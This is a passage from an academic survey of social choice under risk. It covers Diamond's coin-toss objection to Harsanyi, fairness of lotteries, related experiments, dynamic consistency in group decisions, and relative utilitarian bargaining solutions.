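| Give it to Ann | Ann gets the kidney | Ann gets the kidney |

The options differ only if the coin lands tails. The hospital is indifferent about which patient gets the kidney, so independence requires it to be indifferent between the two options. Harsanyi's sum also ranks them equally, since the total is 1 with or without the coin. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a "fair shake". He objected to independence for social decisions but not for individual ones.

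Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the objection conflicts with any theory that satisfies State Dominance, not just expected utility. Under this condition, which is much like Fleurbaey's dominance, one option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good however the uncertainty resolves. Rank-dependent utility, an alternative to expected utility that can accommodate Allais's preferences, also satisfies State Dominance, so a hospital that used it would still be indifferent to the toss.

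Defenders of the toss can cite a long history. Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness*, quotes a play by Euripides in which Clytemnestra protests that the Greeks should have drawn lots to decide whose daughter would die. Epstein and Segal cite the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said the crew should have drawn lots, because this puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards "against partiality and oppression". Borah (2019), in *Individual Sense of Justice and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer*, notes that institutions today use lotteries to allocate public housing, school places, US green cards and military service.

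In these cases, someone must go without the good or bear the burden, so people can be equal only in their chances. Epstein and Segal's condition of randomisation preference expresses a concern for equal chances. It does not imply that groups should always randomise. If Ann and Bob can divide a good and each extra unit benefits them less than the one before, they can share it equally without a lottery.

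### Harsanyi's reply

According to Segal, part of Harsanyi's 1975 reply was that lotteries do not create egalitarian allocations. After the toss, one patient has a kidney and the other does not, just as if the hospital had chosen directly. This is correct, but it does not refute Diamond, who claimed that the toss equalises the patients' chances rather than their results.

Harsanyi also denied that welfare judgements are exempt from the standards of rationality that apply to individuals, and in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978) he argues that policy decisions cannot escape them either. Ma and Safra (2016), in *Fairness and Utilitarianism without Independence*, say he reasoned that a society must be at least as rational as its members. They disagree, and argue that conditions on social decisions should come from social norms such as fairness.

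The usual argument for independence is that only one outcome of a lottery will happen, so the others should not affect how good that outcome is. This is persuasive when Ann chooses a holiday for herself. But when two people have a claim, what might have happened can affect whether the loser has a complaint. If Bob asks why he did not get the kidney, the hospital can reply that he had the same chance as Ann, but only if it tossed the coin. Harsanyi therefore needs a further premise, that whether the hospital tossed the coin has no moral importance, and this does not follow from the claim that groups should be rational.

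Harsanyi advised anyone who finds his sum of utilities too tolerant of inequality to give up the Pareto condition and keep the axioms of rationality. Fleurbaey's ex post approach does this, but it does not explain Diamond's judgement that the coin toss is strictly better, because it ranks the toss as equal to giving the kidney to either patient.

### Has nature already tossed the coin?

Harsanyi's third argument was that artificial lotteries would be superfluous even if randomising were valuable. He asked why a lottery run by officials should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature". Suppose a country must draft one of two people who differ only in eye colour, and the rule is always to draft the one with green eyes rather than blue. Before nature assigned their eye colours, each had the same chance of escaping the draft. And if artificial lotteries are fairer than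 natural ones, it seems we should use genetic engineering to redistribute genes at random, which few people would consider an improvement.

Epstein and Segal reply that their condition favours a lottery only between options that the group ranks equally. Once nature has distributed the genes, people no longer have equal claims to the best ones, so there is no reason for another draw. They add that utilitarianism has the stranger implication, since a group that adds up utilities would be indifferent between leaving everyone's genes alone and reshuffling them. It would also be indifferent to holding a lottery that forced a randomly chosen healthy person to swap organs with someone whose organ had failed. If transplants were free and safe, one person would be ill either way, so the sum would not change. Epstein and Segal's group would prefer not to hold the lottery.

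The draft is a harder case. Whether a lottery is better than always drafting the green-eyed person depends on whether the group is still indifferent between the two people once it knows their eye colours. Epstein and Segal's axioms do not settle this, because they require the group to randomise between equal claims without specifying which past accidents make claims unequal. In its later choices, the group also has to remember earlier draws, or it would want to toss the coin again after each result.

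Ma and Safra prove how much depends on Harsanyi's comparison with nature. They use his impartial observer, who imagines having an equal chance of being Ann or Bob. If Ann is certain to get the kidney, the observer has a half chance of being Ann and therefore a half chance of the kidney. If the observer is certain to be Ann and the hospital tosses a coin, the chance is again one half. A condition they call source indifference requires the observer to find these two situations equally good. They combine it with three others:

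- Impartiality: the observer does not care which of two people they are if both have the same preferences and face the same risks, or if both get the best possible outcome or both get the worst.
- Strong acceptance: if a choice affects only one person, whom the observer has some chance of being, the observer adopts that person's preference.
- Convexity: if two people disagree about two lotteries, a mixture of the lotteries is at least as good as the less favoured one.

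An observer who satisfies all four conditions must add up the members' expected utilities, even though none of the conditions mentions independence. This observer is indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the kidney to Ann. Anyone who accepts the other conditions but strictly prefers the toss must therefore hold that a real lottery is better than an accident of birth. One possible reason is that Bob already exists and has a claim when the hospital tosses the coin, whereas nobody had a claim before the imaginary lottery over identities.

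### Reasons for a coin that expected utility allows

Peitler does not dispute that a coin toss seems attractive. He suggests three explanations, each of which is compatible with an expected-utility group.

Tie-breaking does not explain why a group would strictly prefer to toss a coin. If the toss were even slightly inconvenient, an indifferent group would skip it. The explanation also fails if one person's claim is slightly stronger. Suppose the kidney is worth 1 to Ann and 0.98 to Bob. A group that adds up utilities has no tie to break and gives the kidney to Ann. A group that adds up the square roots of expected utilities still prefers the toss, which scores 1.41, to giving the kidney to Ann, which scores 1.

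Another explanation is that a coin prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend, which was also part of the judge's reasoning in the Holmes case. An expected-utility group can value a lottery for this reason because the lottery improves officials' decisions. Peitler sets this reason aside because he is asking what an unbiased arbitrator should do. Epstein and Segal mention a related motive, the wish to avoid "playing God" when lives are at stake. According to Segal, Harsanyi's answer is that nobody has to follow the coin, so whoever tosses it is still responsible for the result.

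The third explanation is that the members care about the procedure. Bob may mind less about losing if he had a fair chance, and Ann may feel better about winning if Bob had one too. In that case, both are better off if Ann gets the kidney through a public toss than if the hospital gives it to her directly. The group can then prefer the toss simply because it cares about its members' utilities.

Peitler also suggests that fairness could mean giving everyone's interests equal consideration, without making their prospects equal. He cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly in favour of one party in over 94.5% of cases. This is weak evidence about Diamond's example, since most legal disputes are not between people with equally strong claims.

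### Unfairness as part of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome proposed an explanation that does not depend on how Ann and Bob feel. As Bradley and Stefánsson present it, if a lottery is valuable because it is fair, we should include that fairness when we describe its outcomes. We already distinguish getting something honestly from getting it dishonestly. In the same way, "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" can be a different outcome from "Ann gets the kidney and Bob had no chance".

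Suppose unfair treatment reduces Bob's utility by 0.2. If the hospital gives Ann the kidney without a toss, her utility is 1 and Bob's is −0.2, for a sum of 0.8. After a fair toss, the winner has 1 and the loser 0, for a sum of 1. The group can strictly prefer the toss and still satisfy independence, because the toss has different outcomes from the two direct gifts and so is no longer a mixture of them. Harsanyi's theorem still applies, with the effect of unfairness included in the members' utilities.

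To use this method, we need to know when treatment is unfair. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, argues that a utilitarian approach to this question is inadequate. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his view that fairness requires equal treatment of equal claims, and that people with equal claims can be treated perfectly fairly even if none of them gets anything. Throwing the kidney away would therefore be fair to Ann and Bob, but wasteful. The case for the toss depends on the hospital wanting both to benefit someone and to treat the patients equally.

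### What remains if the toss is secret

Peitler asks us to imagine the arbitrator tossing the coin in secret, to separate the value of randomising from its effects on the members. The hospital would announce only that Ann gets the kidney, without ever telling Bob how it decided. Bob could take no comfort from having had a chance, and nobody could check whether the official who tossed the coin had followed the result. Peitler concludes that a rational arbitrator cannot strictly prefer a secret toss to giving the kidney directly to Ann or Bob.

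This conclusion follows if the chances matter only through what the members know or feel, but Broome's approach does not require that. People can wrong us without our finding out, for example by lying to us successfully, and denying Bob a chance might wrong him in the same way. Bradley and Stefánsson hold that having a chance is good for a person whether or not they want it, so on their view a secret toss is still better than no toss.

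Making the toss secret shows why someone wants it. If they no longer want it, they valued its effects, and expected utility can account for their preference. If they still want it, they value the chance itself, and must either include that chance in the outcomes or reject independence for the group.

### Does redescription empty the axioms?

Including chances in the outcomes comes at a price, because without limits it can make any ranking look like expected utility. For example, suppose we describe every outcome $x_k$ of a lottery $L$ as "$x_k$, as a result of $L$", and give it a utility equal to the Nash score $N(L)$. The expected utility of the lottery is then

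$$\sum_k p_k\,u(x_k, L) = \sum_k p_k\,N(L) = N(L).$$

In the kidney example, "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it" each have utility 0.25 after a fair toss and 0 if the hospital chose directly. The Nash product now has an expected-utility form, but only because no two lotteries share an outcome, which also means that independence no longer rules out any preferences.

There is also a technical difficulty, because the vNM theorem assumes that an agent can rank every lottery over the outcomes. If one outcome is "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss", the agent has to rank a lottery that produces this outcome with certainty. But no such lottery could exist, because a toss that Ann is certain to win is not fair.

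A defender of redescription can allow only distinctions that matter morally, such as being honest, and exclude those that don't, such as the date on the coin. Diamond and Harsanyi disagree about whether a fair chance matters morally, and the axioms alone do not decide this. If it does matter, the group can prefer the toss and still satisfy the axioms; otherwise, the preference is a mistake.

Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to treat chances explicitly as goods. In their theory, agents have preferences about chances as well as outcomes, so the value of an outcome can depend on the lottery that produced it. They suggest that chances, like money, have decreasing marginal value, which would also explain why people tend to prefer known probabilities to unknown ones. Suppose a certain kidney is worth 1 to each patient and a half chance of it is worth 0.6. The toss is then worth 1.2 in total, compared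 with 1 for giving the kidney to either patient outright, so even a planner who only adds up what is good for each person prefers the toss.

Bradley and Stefánsson admit that the theory may be too permissive without further constraints. It can also favour unequal lotteries between people with equal needs. If a chance $q$ of getting the kidney is worth $\sqrt{q}$ to Ann and $q$ to Bob, the total is highest, at 1.25, when Ann gets the kidney with probability 1/4. A fair coin gives a total of 1.21. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this kind of result, although they note that planners rarely know enough about people's attitudes to risk to act on it.

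Borah also starts from the members' preferences. Ann might rather have a 90% chance of getting the kidney, with Bob getting it otherwise, than get it for certain, because she wants Bob to have some chance. She also prefers getting it herself to Bob getting it, so she ranks the lottery above both of its outcomes, and her own preferences violate independence. Borah shows that an impartial observer can arrive at a concern for fair procedures by adding up such preferences. In this approach, as in Bradley and Stefánsson's, the group can use a simple sum, but at least some members no longer maximise expected utility over who gets the item.

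### What people choose in experiments

Experiments can test whether people have the preference Diamond described, but not whether it is rational. Many people have Allais's preferences, for example, and that has not settled whether those preferences are rational.

Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher (2013), in *On the Difference between Social and Private Goods*, gave participants three options: keep more money, keep less so that another participant gets more, or toss a coin between the two. Of these participants, 28% chose the coin and another 28% chose to keep less. In a parallel experiment, different participants chose among more money, less money with a coffee mug, and a coin toss between the two, and only 6% chose the coin.

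Further treatments provide evidence on two of Peitler's explanations. The results were similar when tossing the coin cost money, which indifferent participants would have avoided, so tie-breaking is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They were also similar when the recipient was a charity that knew nothing about the choice, so participants were not simply trying to look fair to the recipient, though they may have wanted to feel fair themselves. If so, including this feeling in the description of the outcomes could make their choices consistent with expected utility.

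In *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk* (Krawczyk and Le Lec, 2010), participants could share their chance of winning a prize with a passive second player. Each participant made decisions under two conditions, one in which the players' draws were independent, so both could win, and one in which one player's success meant the other's failure. Under the second condition, someone who cares only about outcomes and would rather win than lose should keep the whole chance, because giving any of it away makes the worse outcome more likely. A substantial fraction of participants shared anyway, but they shared less than when the draws were independent, which suggests that they cared about the final distribution as well as the chances. *Social decisions under risk* (2008), a working paper on the same kind of game, also varied whether the prize was worth more to one player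 than to the other.

Borah reports that participants in such games give away a chance of about 0.1 on average, far less than the even split that Diamond's example calls for. But they are giving up their own chances, whereas the hospital has no stake in who gets the kidney. Levati and Nardi found that people were more likely to share, and gave more, when the moral distance between the players was reduced. Reducing the social distance had less effect.

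People sometimes choose a lottery for reasons other than fairness, or without preferring it at all. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that a sizable fraction of people randomise in every kind of decision they tested, even when one option is plainly better. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, ran a two-part experiment to distinguish a strict preference for mixtures from random error and from uncertainty about one's own preferences. Fewer than 15% of observations fitted a strict preference. The low figure for coffee mugs suggests that the coin has a special appeal when another person is involved, but some of the 28% who tossed it may have been unsure what they wanted.

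## What happens when the group learns something new?

So far, the group has decided once, before learning the outcome of any lottery. Real groups often learn something partway through and can reconsider. If a group's ranking violates independence, the group may prefer one plan before the news and a different one afterwards, even though no member has changed their mind. Critics argue that outsiders could exploit these changes of plan. Their objection doesn't depend on whether coin tosses are fair.

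### A couple choosing where to live

Garrabrant, who defends rankings like the Nash product, gives the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob, choosing where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, and if he does, they will move there. Bob would like California much better than either city, while Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They need to decide where to go if the offer doesn't come.

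Garrabrant gives no utilities, so the numbers below are only an illustration. They measure each party's gain over failing to agree, so failing to agree is worth 0 to both.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| California | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.516 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.470 |

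The couple ranks Boston above Atlanta, but when we mix an 80% chance of California into both, it ranks the mixture with Atlanta higher. This reversal violates independence. It happens because the chance of California already gives Bob a high expected utility, so the product rises more if the fallback favours Alice. With these numbers, Atlanta is the better fallback whenever the probability of California is above 1/7.

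The reversal remains even if the couple can choose by lottery. If Atlanta and Boston were the only options, a lottery with a 3/8 chance of Atlanta would have the highest product. When the couple is choosing a fallback to California, Atlanta for certain has a higher product than any lottery between the two cities.

Suppose the offer doesn't come. If the couple bargains again between the two cities, it chooses Boston, although it had planned on Atlanta. The couple is dynamically inconsistent, because it does not carry out the plan it preferred before the news. Alice and Bob are each consistent, because Alice wanted Atlanta as the fallback all along and Bob wanted Boston.

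### How consistency leads to independence

In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson identify two assumptions behind arguments of this kind. One is consequentialism, which in decision theory means that a choice depends only on what can still happen. The other is reduction, which requires a group to rank plans the same way it ranks the lotteries they amount to.

Together with dynamic consistency, these assumptions imply independence. Suppose a group prefers B to A, but will choose between them only if a chance event doesn't produce C. If C doesn't happen, consequentialism implies that the group still chooses B. Dynamic consistency then implies that it preferred the plan with B from the start. By reduction, it therefore prefers a lottery between C and B to the same lottery with A in place of B, as independence requires. The economist Peter Hammond published a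 theorem along these lines in 1988, and Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, shares an AI-written summary of it that Hammond endorsed.

A group that violates independence must therefore give up at least one of the three assumptions. The couple can bargain again, which gives up dynamic consistency, or keep to its plan, which gives up consequentialism. Otherwise, it can accept independence and stop ranking plans by the product.

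### Bargaining again

Suppose the couple plans to go to California if possible and otherwise to Boston. An estate agent offers to change the fallback to Atlanta for a fee that lowers each person's utility by 0.01. This raises the product from 0.47 to 0.50, so they accept. Bob then doesn't get the job, and the agent offers to change Atlanta back to Boston for another fee. Boston after two fees has a product of 0.33, compared with 0.29 for Atlanta after one, so they accept again and have paid two fees to return to their original plan. If Bob had got the job, they would have paid one fee to change a fallback they didn't use.

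A couple that foresaw the second trade would refuse the first. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice: the couple predicts what it will do later and treats that as fixed. But this leaves it with the Boston plan. It prefers the Atlanta plan, so it would pay for a contract that forces it to move to Atlanta if the job falls through. At a cost of 0.01 to each partner, the contract has a product of 0.50, and the couple buys it, although it could have carried out the same plan for free. Sophisticated choice therefore prevents the repeated trades but still allows a money pump.

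Reopening the decision also creates a conflict within the couple, because Bob gains from it and Alice loses. Bob expects 0.94 if they bargain after the news and 0.86 if they keep to the Atlanta plan, while Alice expects 0.5 and 0.6 respectively. Bob therefore has a reason to put off discussing the fallback, and Alice has a reason to press for a binding agreement early.

### Keeping to the plan

Garrabrant answers that the couple should refuse to pay for the switch to Boston, because it is happy to move to Atlanta. Bob would have done very well if the job had come through, so he can accept a loss now that it hasn't. Philosophers call this resolute choice. A couple that reasons this way never undoes its own trades and does not need to buy a contract, so neither form of exploitation works.

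Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) defends a similar view with the example of a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children, Abby and Ben. She strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child directly. Abby wins the toss, and Ben argues that, by his mother's own preferences, she should toss the coin again. She replies that he had his chance. For Machina, a risk that someone has already borne has been consumed, but it can still matter for what to do next.

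Bradley and Stefánsson's arithmetic supports the mother's refusal to toss again. If she tosses again whenever Ben loses, his overall chance of the treat is 3/4 and Abby's is 1/4. She could give Abby the same right to another toss, but then every loser could demand one and nobody would ever get the treat.

Bradley and Stefánsson argue that the mother need not be forcing herself to follow a plan she no longer likes, if having a chance is good for a child in itself. In their main example, an official can give a good to Cat, or toss a coin between Ann and Bob at a small loss to the winner. Once the coin has landed, giving the good to Cat would avoid the loss. But it would also take back the chances that the toss gave Ann and Bob, so an official who values those chances still has a reason to give the good to the winner.

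This defence is weaker for Garrabrant's couple. Bob may not feel that he benefited from a job he didn't get, and he might find it strange to accept a worse city in return. Unless he sees the lost chance as a benefit, the couple's reason to choose Atlanta is that they agreed to it.

Garrabrant connects the couple's behaviour with updateless decision theory, a proposal from online discussions in 2009. An updateless agent works out which policy would have seemed best before it observed anything, and follows it even after learning that some of the possibilities behind it did not happen. In a second version of the story, the employer withdraws the offer after the couple has accepted it, and they had never discussed a fallback. Alice and Bob might reason that they would have chosen Atlanta if they had thought about it earlier, and so go there now. This is more demanding for Bob than the first version,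 because he must keep an agreement that he would have made but never did.

An updateless agent can satisfy independence. The original version of updateless decision theory does, because it ranks whole policies by their expected utility. The couple violates independence because it ranks policies by a product.

In an online debate in 2026, critics of independence compared it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before they discovered consistent geometries without it. They argued that Hammond's result does not show that independence is necessary for avoiding exploitation, since an agent can also avoid exploitation by always following its plans. This is correct, and the Atlanta plan is an example. Less convincingly, they claimed that an investor who maximises the long-run growth of wealth violates independence. For repeated bets that multiply wealth,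 this amounts to Kelly betting, which is compatible with expected utility. Others objected that resolute choice may require people to act against the preferences they have when they act, and that it gives special importance to the moment when they made the plan.

### Accepting independence

A weighted-sum rule avoids the reversal. If the couple moves to Boston instead of Atlanta, Alice loses 0.5 and Bob gains 0.4, so Boston ranks higher if Bob's weight is more than 1.25 times Alice's, and Atlanta ranks higher if it is less. The chance of California doesn't affect this ranking, so the couple has no reason to change plans after the news, and nobody can sell them a switch or a contract. However, the couple can no longer favour Alice in the fallback on the grounds that Bob has better prospects elsewhere, which was the reason for the Atlanta plan.

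A critic of Garrabrant suggested that Bob could pay Alice to move to Boston, and that both would prefer this to a fixed plan. Garrabrant agrees that if they could transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum at that rate and then compensate each other. With the numbers above and a one-to-one rate, they would choose Atlanta with or without the chance of California, because Atlanta's total is 1.3 and Boston's is 1.2. The example assumes that they cannot compensate each other efficiently for such a large decision.

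Another critic tried to reconcile the Atlanta plan with independence by including the job offer in the description of each outcome, so that "Atlanta, without an offer" and "Atlanta, with an offer" have separate utilities. This works for a single probability of California, but not for several. If the probability were 10% instead of 80%, Boston would have the higher product as the fallback, by 0.365 to 0.352. In both cases the couple ends up choosing between the same two cities without an offer, so a utility function that depends only on the city and the offer must rank them the same way. To reproduce the couple's choices, the outcomes would also have to include how likely the offer was. Independence would then rule out very little, as it did when we put no limits on including the fairness of a coin toss in its outcomes.

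### Agreeing before or after the uncertainty resolves

Bob would rather bargain after the news and Alice before it, so the timing of the negotiation affects its result. *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson 1981) shows which rules avoid this effect. Its theorems apply to rules that choose a point from each bargaining set, so they do not assume that the group ranks lotteries. The sets are convex, and they are also comprehensive, which means that members who can reach some combination of utilities can also reach any lower one.

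Suppose a coin toss determines whether the members face bargaining set $S$ or bargaining set $T$, and let $F$ be the rule. If they agree after the toss, their expected utilities are the average of $F(S)$ and $F(T)$. If they agree before it, they can make a separate plan for each result, so they choose from all the averages of a point in $S$ and a point in $T$. Linearity requires the timing to make no difference:

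$$F\left(\tfrac12S+\tfrac12T\right) = \tfrac12F(S)+\tfrac12F(T),$$

and likewise for any other odds. Concavity requires only that no member lose by agreeing early, so it replaces the equals sign with "at least as much for every member".

For example, suppose Ann and Bob will use a lottery to decide who gets a prize, and a coin toss determines what the prize is worth to each of them. On heads, it is worth 4 to Ann and 2 to Bob. On tails, it is worth 2 to Ann and 4 to Bob. If they agree after the toss, the Nash solution gives each of them a 50% chance of winning the prize, so before the toss each has an expected utility of 1.5. If they agree before the toss, the Nash solution gives the prize to Ann on heads and to Bob on tails, because this maximizes the product of their expected utilities, which are then 2 each. The table compares the Nash solution with two other rules.

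| Rule | Each expects if they agree after the toss | Each expects if they agree before it |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 1.5 | 2 |
| Equal gains | 1.33 | 2 |
| Sum of utilities | 2 | 2 |

Maximising the sum is unaffected because the plan with the highest total already picks the option with the highest total for each result of the coin toss. Myerson proves that any linear and Pareto efficient rule must be utilitarian, meaning it maximises a weighted sum of utilities. Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion, but Myerson's argument starts from the timing of agreements.

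His second theorem replaces linearity with concavity and adds independence of irrelevant alternatives. The rule must then be either utilitarian or egalitarian. To see why the egalitarian rule satisfies concavity, suppose the members would agree on equal gains after either result of the toss. The plan that combines those two agreements gives them equal expected gains and is available before the toss. The rule chooses a different plan only if both members can get more.

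The Nash product is efficient and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so it must violate concavity. In the example above, Ann and Bob both gain from agreeing early, but in Garrabrant's couple, agreeing early lowers Bob's expected utility from 0.94 to 0.86. Even if the couple could toss a coin over the fallback, he would expect 0.91 by waiting.

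### Sequences of choices that leave everyone worse off

Ex ante rules respect preferences that all members share. Gustafsson argues in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* that this advantage disappears when the group chooses after some of the uncertainty has resolved. Ex ante prioritarianism, like the square-root rule, sums a concave function of each person's expected well-being, which gives extra weight to people whose expected well-being is low.

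A case of the same form as Gustafsson's, with square roots and specific numbers, starts with a coin toss:

| | Equal option | Unequal option |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Ann 4, Bob 4 | Ann 8, Bob 1 |
| Tails | Ann 4, Bob 4 | Ann 1, Bob 8 |

After either result of the toss, the group compares 4 for the equal option with 3.83 for the unequal one, so it chooses the equal option and both members get 4. But if the group always chose the unequal option, each member's expected utility before the toss would be 4.5. Both would prefer that plan, so the group violates a sequential form of ex ante Pareto. The Nash product leads to the same problem, since it is 16 for the equal option and 8 for the unequal one. A group that adds up utilities avoids the problem because it chooses the unequal option each time. Gustafsson proves that such a case exists for every strictly increasing and strictly concave function.

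A resolute group could compare whole plans before the toss, choose the one that gives each member an expected 4.5, and stick to it. One of Gustafsson's two objections is that after the coin lands heads, when no uncertainty remains, this group gives Ann 8 and Bob 1 although it could have given them 4 each. This conflicts with the prioritarian idea that benefits matter more for people who are worse off.

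The other objection is that the starting point is arbitrary, since we could always choose an earlier one. If every agent starts from the first choice they ever faced, the problem can return. Suppose one official makes their first choice after heads and another makes theirs after tails. Both would choose the equal option, and together they would carry out the plan Ann and Bob like less. If everyone instead starts from the beginning of time, it is unclear how to assign an expected well-being to people who might never have existed.

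These objections are easier to answer for a couple or two firms, which can start from the day they reached an agreement, than for a whole society, which has no such date. Fleurbaey and colleagues still consider dynamic inconsistency a smaller problem for ex ante rules than violating dominance, because they think Epstein and Segal offer a way to repair the inconsistency.

### Reversals in an experiment

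In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) tested whether people keep to a fair plan when they learn more. Each participant helped assign twenty lottery tickets to two poor families in Kenya, one of which would receive 10 dollars. A computer assigned ten of the tickets, and the participant assigned the other ten. If the computer gave all of its tickets to family A, the participant could equalise the chances by giving the other ten to family B.

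After some of these decisions, participants learned that one of their tickets had won, but not which one, and could reassign their tickets. Someone who reasoned like Machina's mother would leave them all with family B, because family A had already had its chance. Splitting them evenly would raise A's overall chance to 75%, since A would already have won half the time and would now win half of the remaining cases.

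In 44% of cases, participants first equalised the overall chances and then, after the news, split their own tickets evenly. In only 17% of cases, they equalised the overall chances and kept to that after the news. Earlier experience with the task did not eliminate the reversals. In a separate treatment, Andreoni and colleagues offered to add 5 dollars to the prize if participants gave all their tickets to the family they had favoured less. Participants refused 47% of the time, so their first choices were not just a way of breaking ties.

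People who regard their later choice as a mistake should want to prevent it. When participants could give up the option to revise, they did so 41% of the time, and they asked to keep it 30% of the time. But those who had switched from equal overall chances to an even split at both earlier opportunities gave up the option only 17% of the time. People who had never revised gave it up most often, perhaps only to avoid entering their choice twice.

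In another treatment, participants gave instructions before the news. For the case where the winning ticket was one of theirs, 57% of the instructions split their tickets evenly, and only 16% equalised the overall chances. Many participants therefore planned the reversal in advance. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common rule is simply to treat the families equally in whatever decision is at hand. People who follow this rule carry out their plans, even though the overall chances end up unequal. The participants were university students allocating small sums to strangers, so they may behave differently when their own interests are at stake.

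Andreoni and colleagues see a similar pattern in public policy. A society might consider it fair to offer everyone affordable health insurance before they fall ill. Once some people have declined it and become ill, it may want to require insurers to cover them at ordinary prices. If people expect this, fewer will buy insurance while healthy.

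## How could a group that insists on expected utility set its weights?

A group that keeps independence and respects ex ante Pareto must, by Harsanyi's theorem, rank lotteries by a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but it still has to choose the weights. It could divide each member's gain by the most that member could gain. Or it could hold one Nash bargain and divide each member's later gains by what that member gained in the bargain.

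### Relative utilitarianism

The first method is relative utilitarianism, which puts every member's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds them up. In bargaining, 0 stands for disagreement and 1 for the best that the member could get. With disagreement utilities set to 0 and $m_i$ as member $i$'s largest possible gain, the rule selects whatever maximises

$$\frac{u_1}{m_1} + \frac{u_2}{m_2} + \dots + \frac{u_n}{m_n}.$$

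Peitler proves that this is the only rule that satisfies six axioms. The rule may select several points, and the bargaining set need not include lotteries. Three of the axioms are Pareto efficiency, scale invariance and no benefit of randomisation, under which outcomes selected without lotteries stay selected when lotteries become available. The others are:

- Convexity: if the rule selects two points from a convex set, it also selects every mixture of them.
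- Weak symmetry: if the bargaining set looks the same when members swap places, so does the set of selected points.
- Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives (weak IIA): removing options does not change which of the remaining ones the rule selects, as long as at least one selected option remains and each member's best stays the same.

Convexity and no benefit of randomisation follow from maximising expected utility. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions satisfy the other four axioms, so the theorem is aimed at people who like those solutions but want the group to maximise expected utility. Symmetry has to be weak because some sets contain no fair compromise. If the members can reach only (1, 0.9), (0.9, 1) and the disagreement point (0, 0), a rule that required equal gains would select disagreement. IIA has to be weak because Nash's full version contradicts the other five axioms.

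The proof for two members resembles Nash's. It uses units in which each member's highest utility is 1, and starts with the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, x) and (x, 1), for some x between 0 and 1. Only the last two are efficient, so by weak symmetry the rule selects both. Allowing lotteries turns the set into a square with one corner cut off. The rule still selects both points, because there is no benefit of randomisation. By convexity it also selects every point on the line between them, where $u_1 + u_2 = 1 + x$, and by efficiency it selects nothing else.

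Take any other bargaining set in which each member's best is 1, and let $1+x$ be the highest sum it offers. This set fits inside the square with the missing corner and touches the cut. Removing the points outside the set leaves each member's best unchanged, so by weak IIA the rule selects the set's points on the cut, which are those with the highest sum. Scale invariance extends the result to other units. Pivato's *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* gave an earlier axiomatisation for convex sets.

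Without weak symmetry, the axioms allow unequal weights, which could represent differences in bargaining power. They also allow stranger rules, such as adding the scaled gains and breaking every tie in Ann's favour. Peitler excludes these stranger rules with a continuity axiom and the bargaining form of vNM independence.

A group can also drop scale invariance if the size of its utility numbers is meaningful. If Ann would pay 100 dollars for an item and Bob would pay 50, giving it to Ann seems reasonable, but a scale-invariant rule has to treat the case as if both would pay 50. Peitler shows that dropping scale invariance and restoring the full IIA leaves only one rule, the plain sum of utilities.

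### Which options set the scale?

A scale from 0 to 1 needs a worst option and a best one, and these depend on which options are considered. Peitler and Schlag offer two ways to choose them, by relaxing two restrictions that Arrow placed on the information a group may use. Arrow's independence condition prevents members' preferences over unavailable options from affecting how the group ranks the available ones (the menu). Menu independence, which Arrow assumed but did not list, requires the ranking of two options to stay the same when the other options on the menu change. No rule can satisfy both conditions together with the vNM axioms, strong ex ante Pareto and anonymity.

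Peitler and Schlag weaken one restriction at a time, using the idea of a comparable option. An option is comparable to a set if each member finds it exactly as good as some lottery over that set, though the lottery may differ from member to member. Adding a comparable option to the set therefore never extends any member's utility scale. If the group keeps Arrow's independence condition but applies menu independence only to comparable options, it must add up utilities scaled from the worst to the best option on the menu. If it keeps menu independence and weakens Arrow's condition in the same way, it must add up utilities scaled over all options possible in the setting, available or not. Both theorems require at least $2n+4$ possible options for $n$ members.

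The weights are equal because of "polar" options, each of which is best for one member and worst for all the others. Peitler and Schlag show that a group that treats its members alike must be indifferent between polar options. In a weighted sum, Ann's polar option scores her weight and Bob's scores his, so the two weights must be equal. Polar options may not be available, but adding them changes nothing if they are comparable to the existing options.

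The two versions can disagree sharply. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example about five kindergarten children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If x and y are the only options, the menu-based scale gives each of the four children 1 for x and 0 for y, however little they care about the extra toy, so x wins by 4 to 1. On any menu of two options, the menu-based version is majority voting. The version based on all possible options also counts outcomes in which one of the four dies. On that scale, one toy makes almost no difference to a child's score, so y wins easily.

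Their pricing example shows the difference in an ordinary policy decision. A monopolist can charge students 20 dollars and adults 35, or a government can make it charge everyone 30. Peitler and Schlag measure each group's surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay:

| | Separate prices | One price | If the good were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | 10,000 | 2,500 | 40,000 |
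| Adults' surplus | 61,250 | 80,000 | 245,000 |

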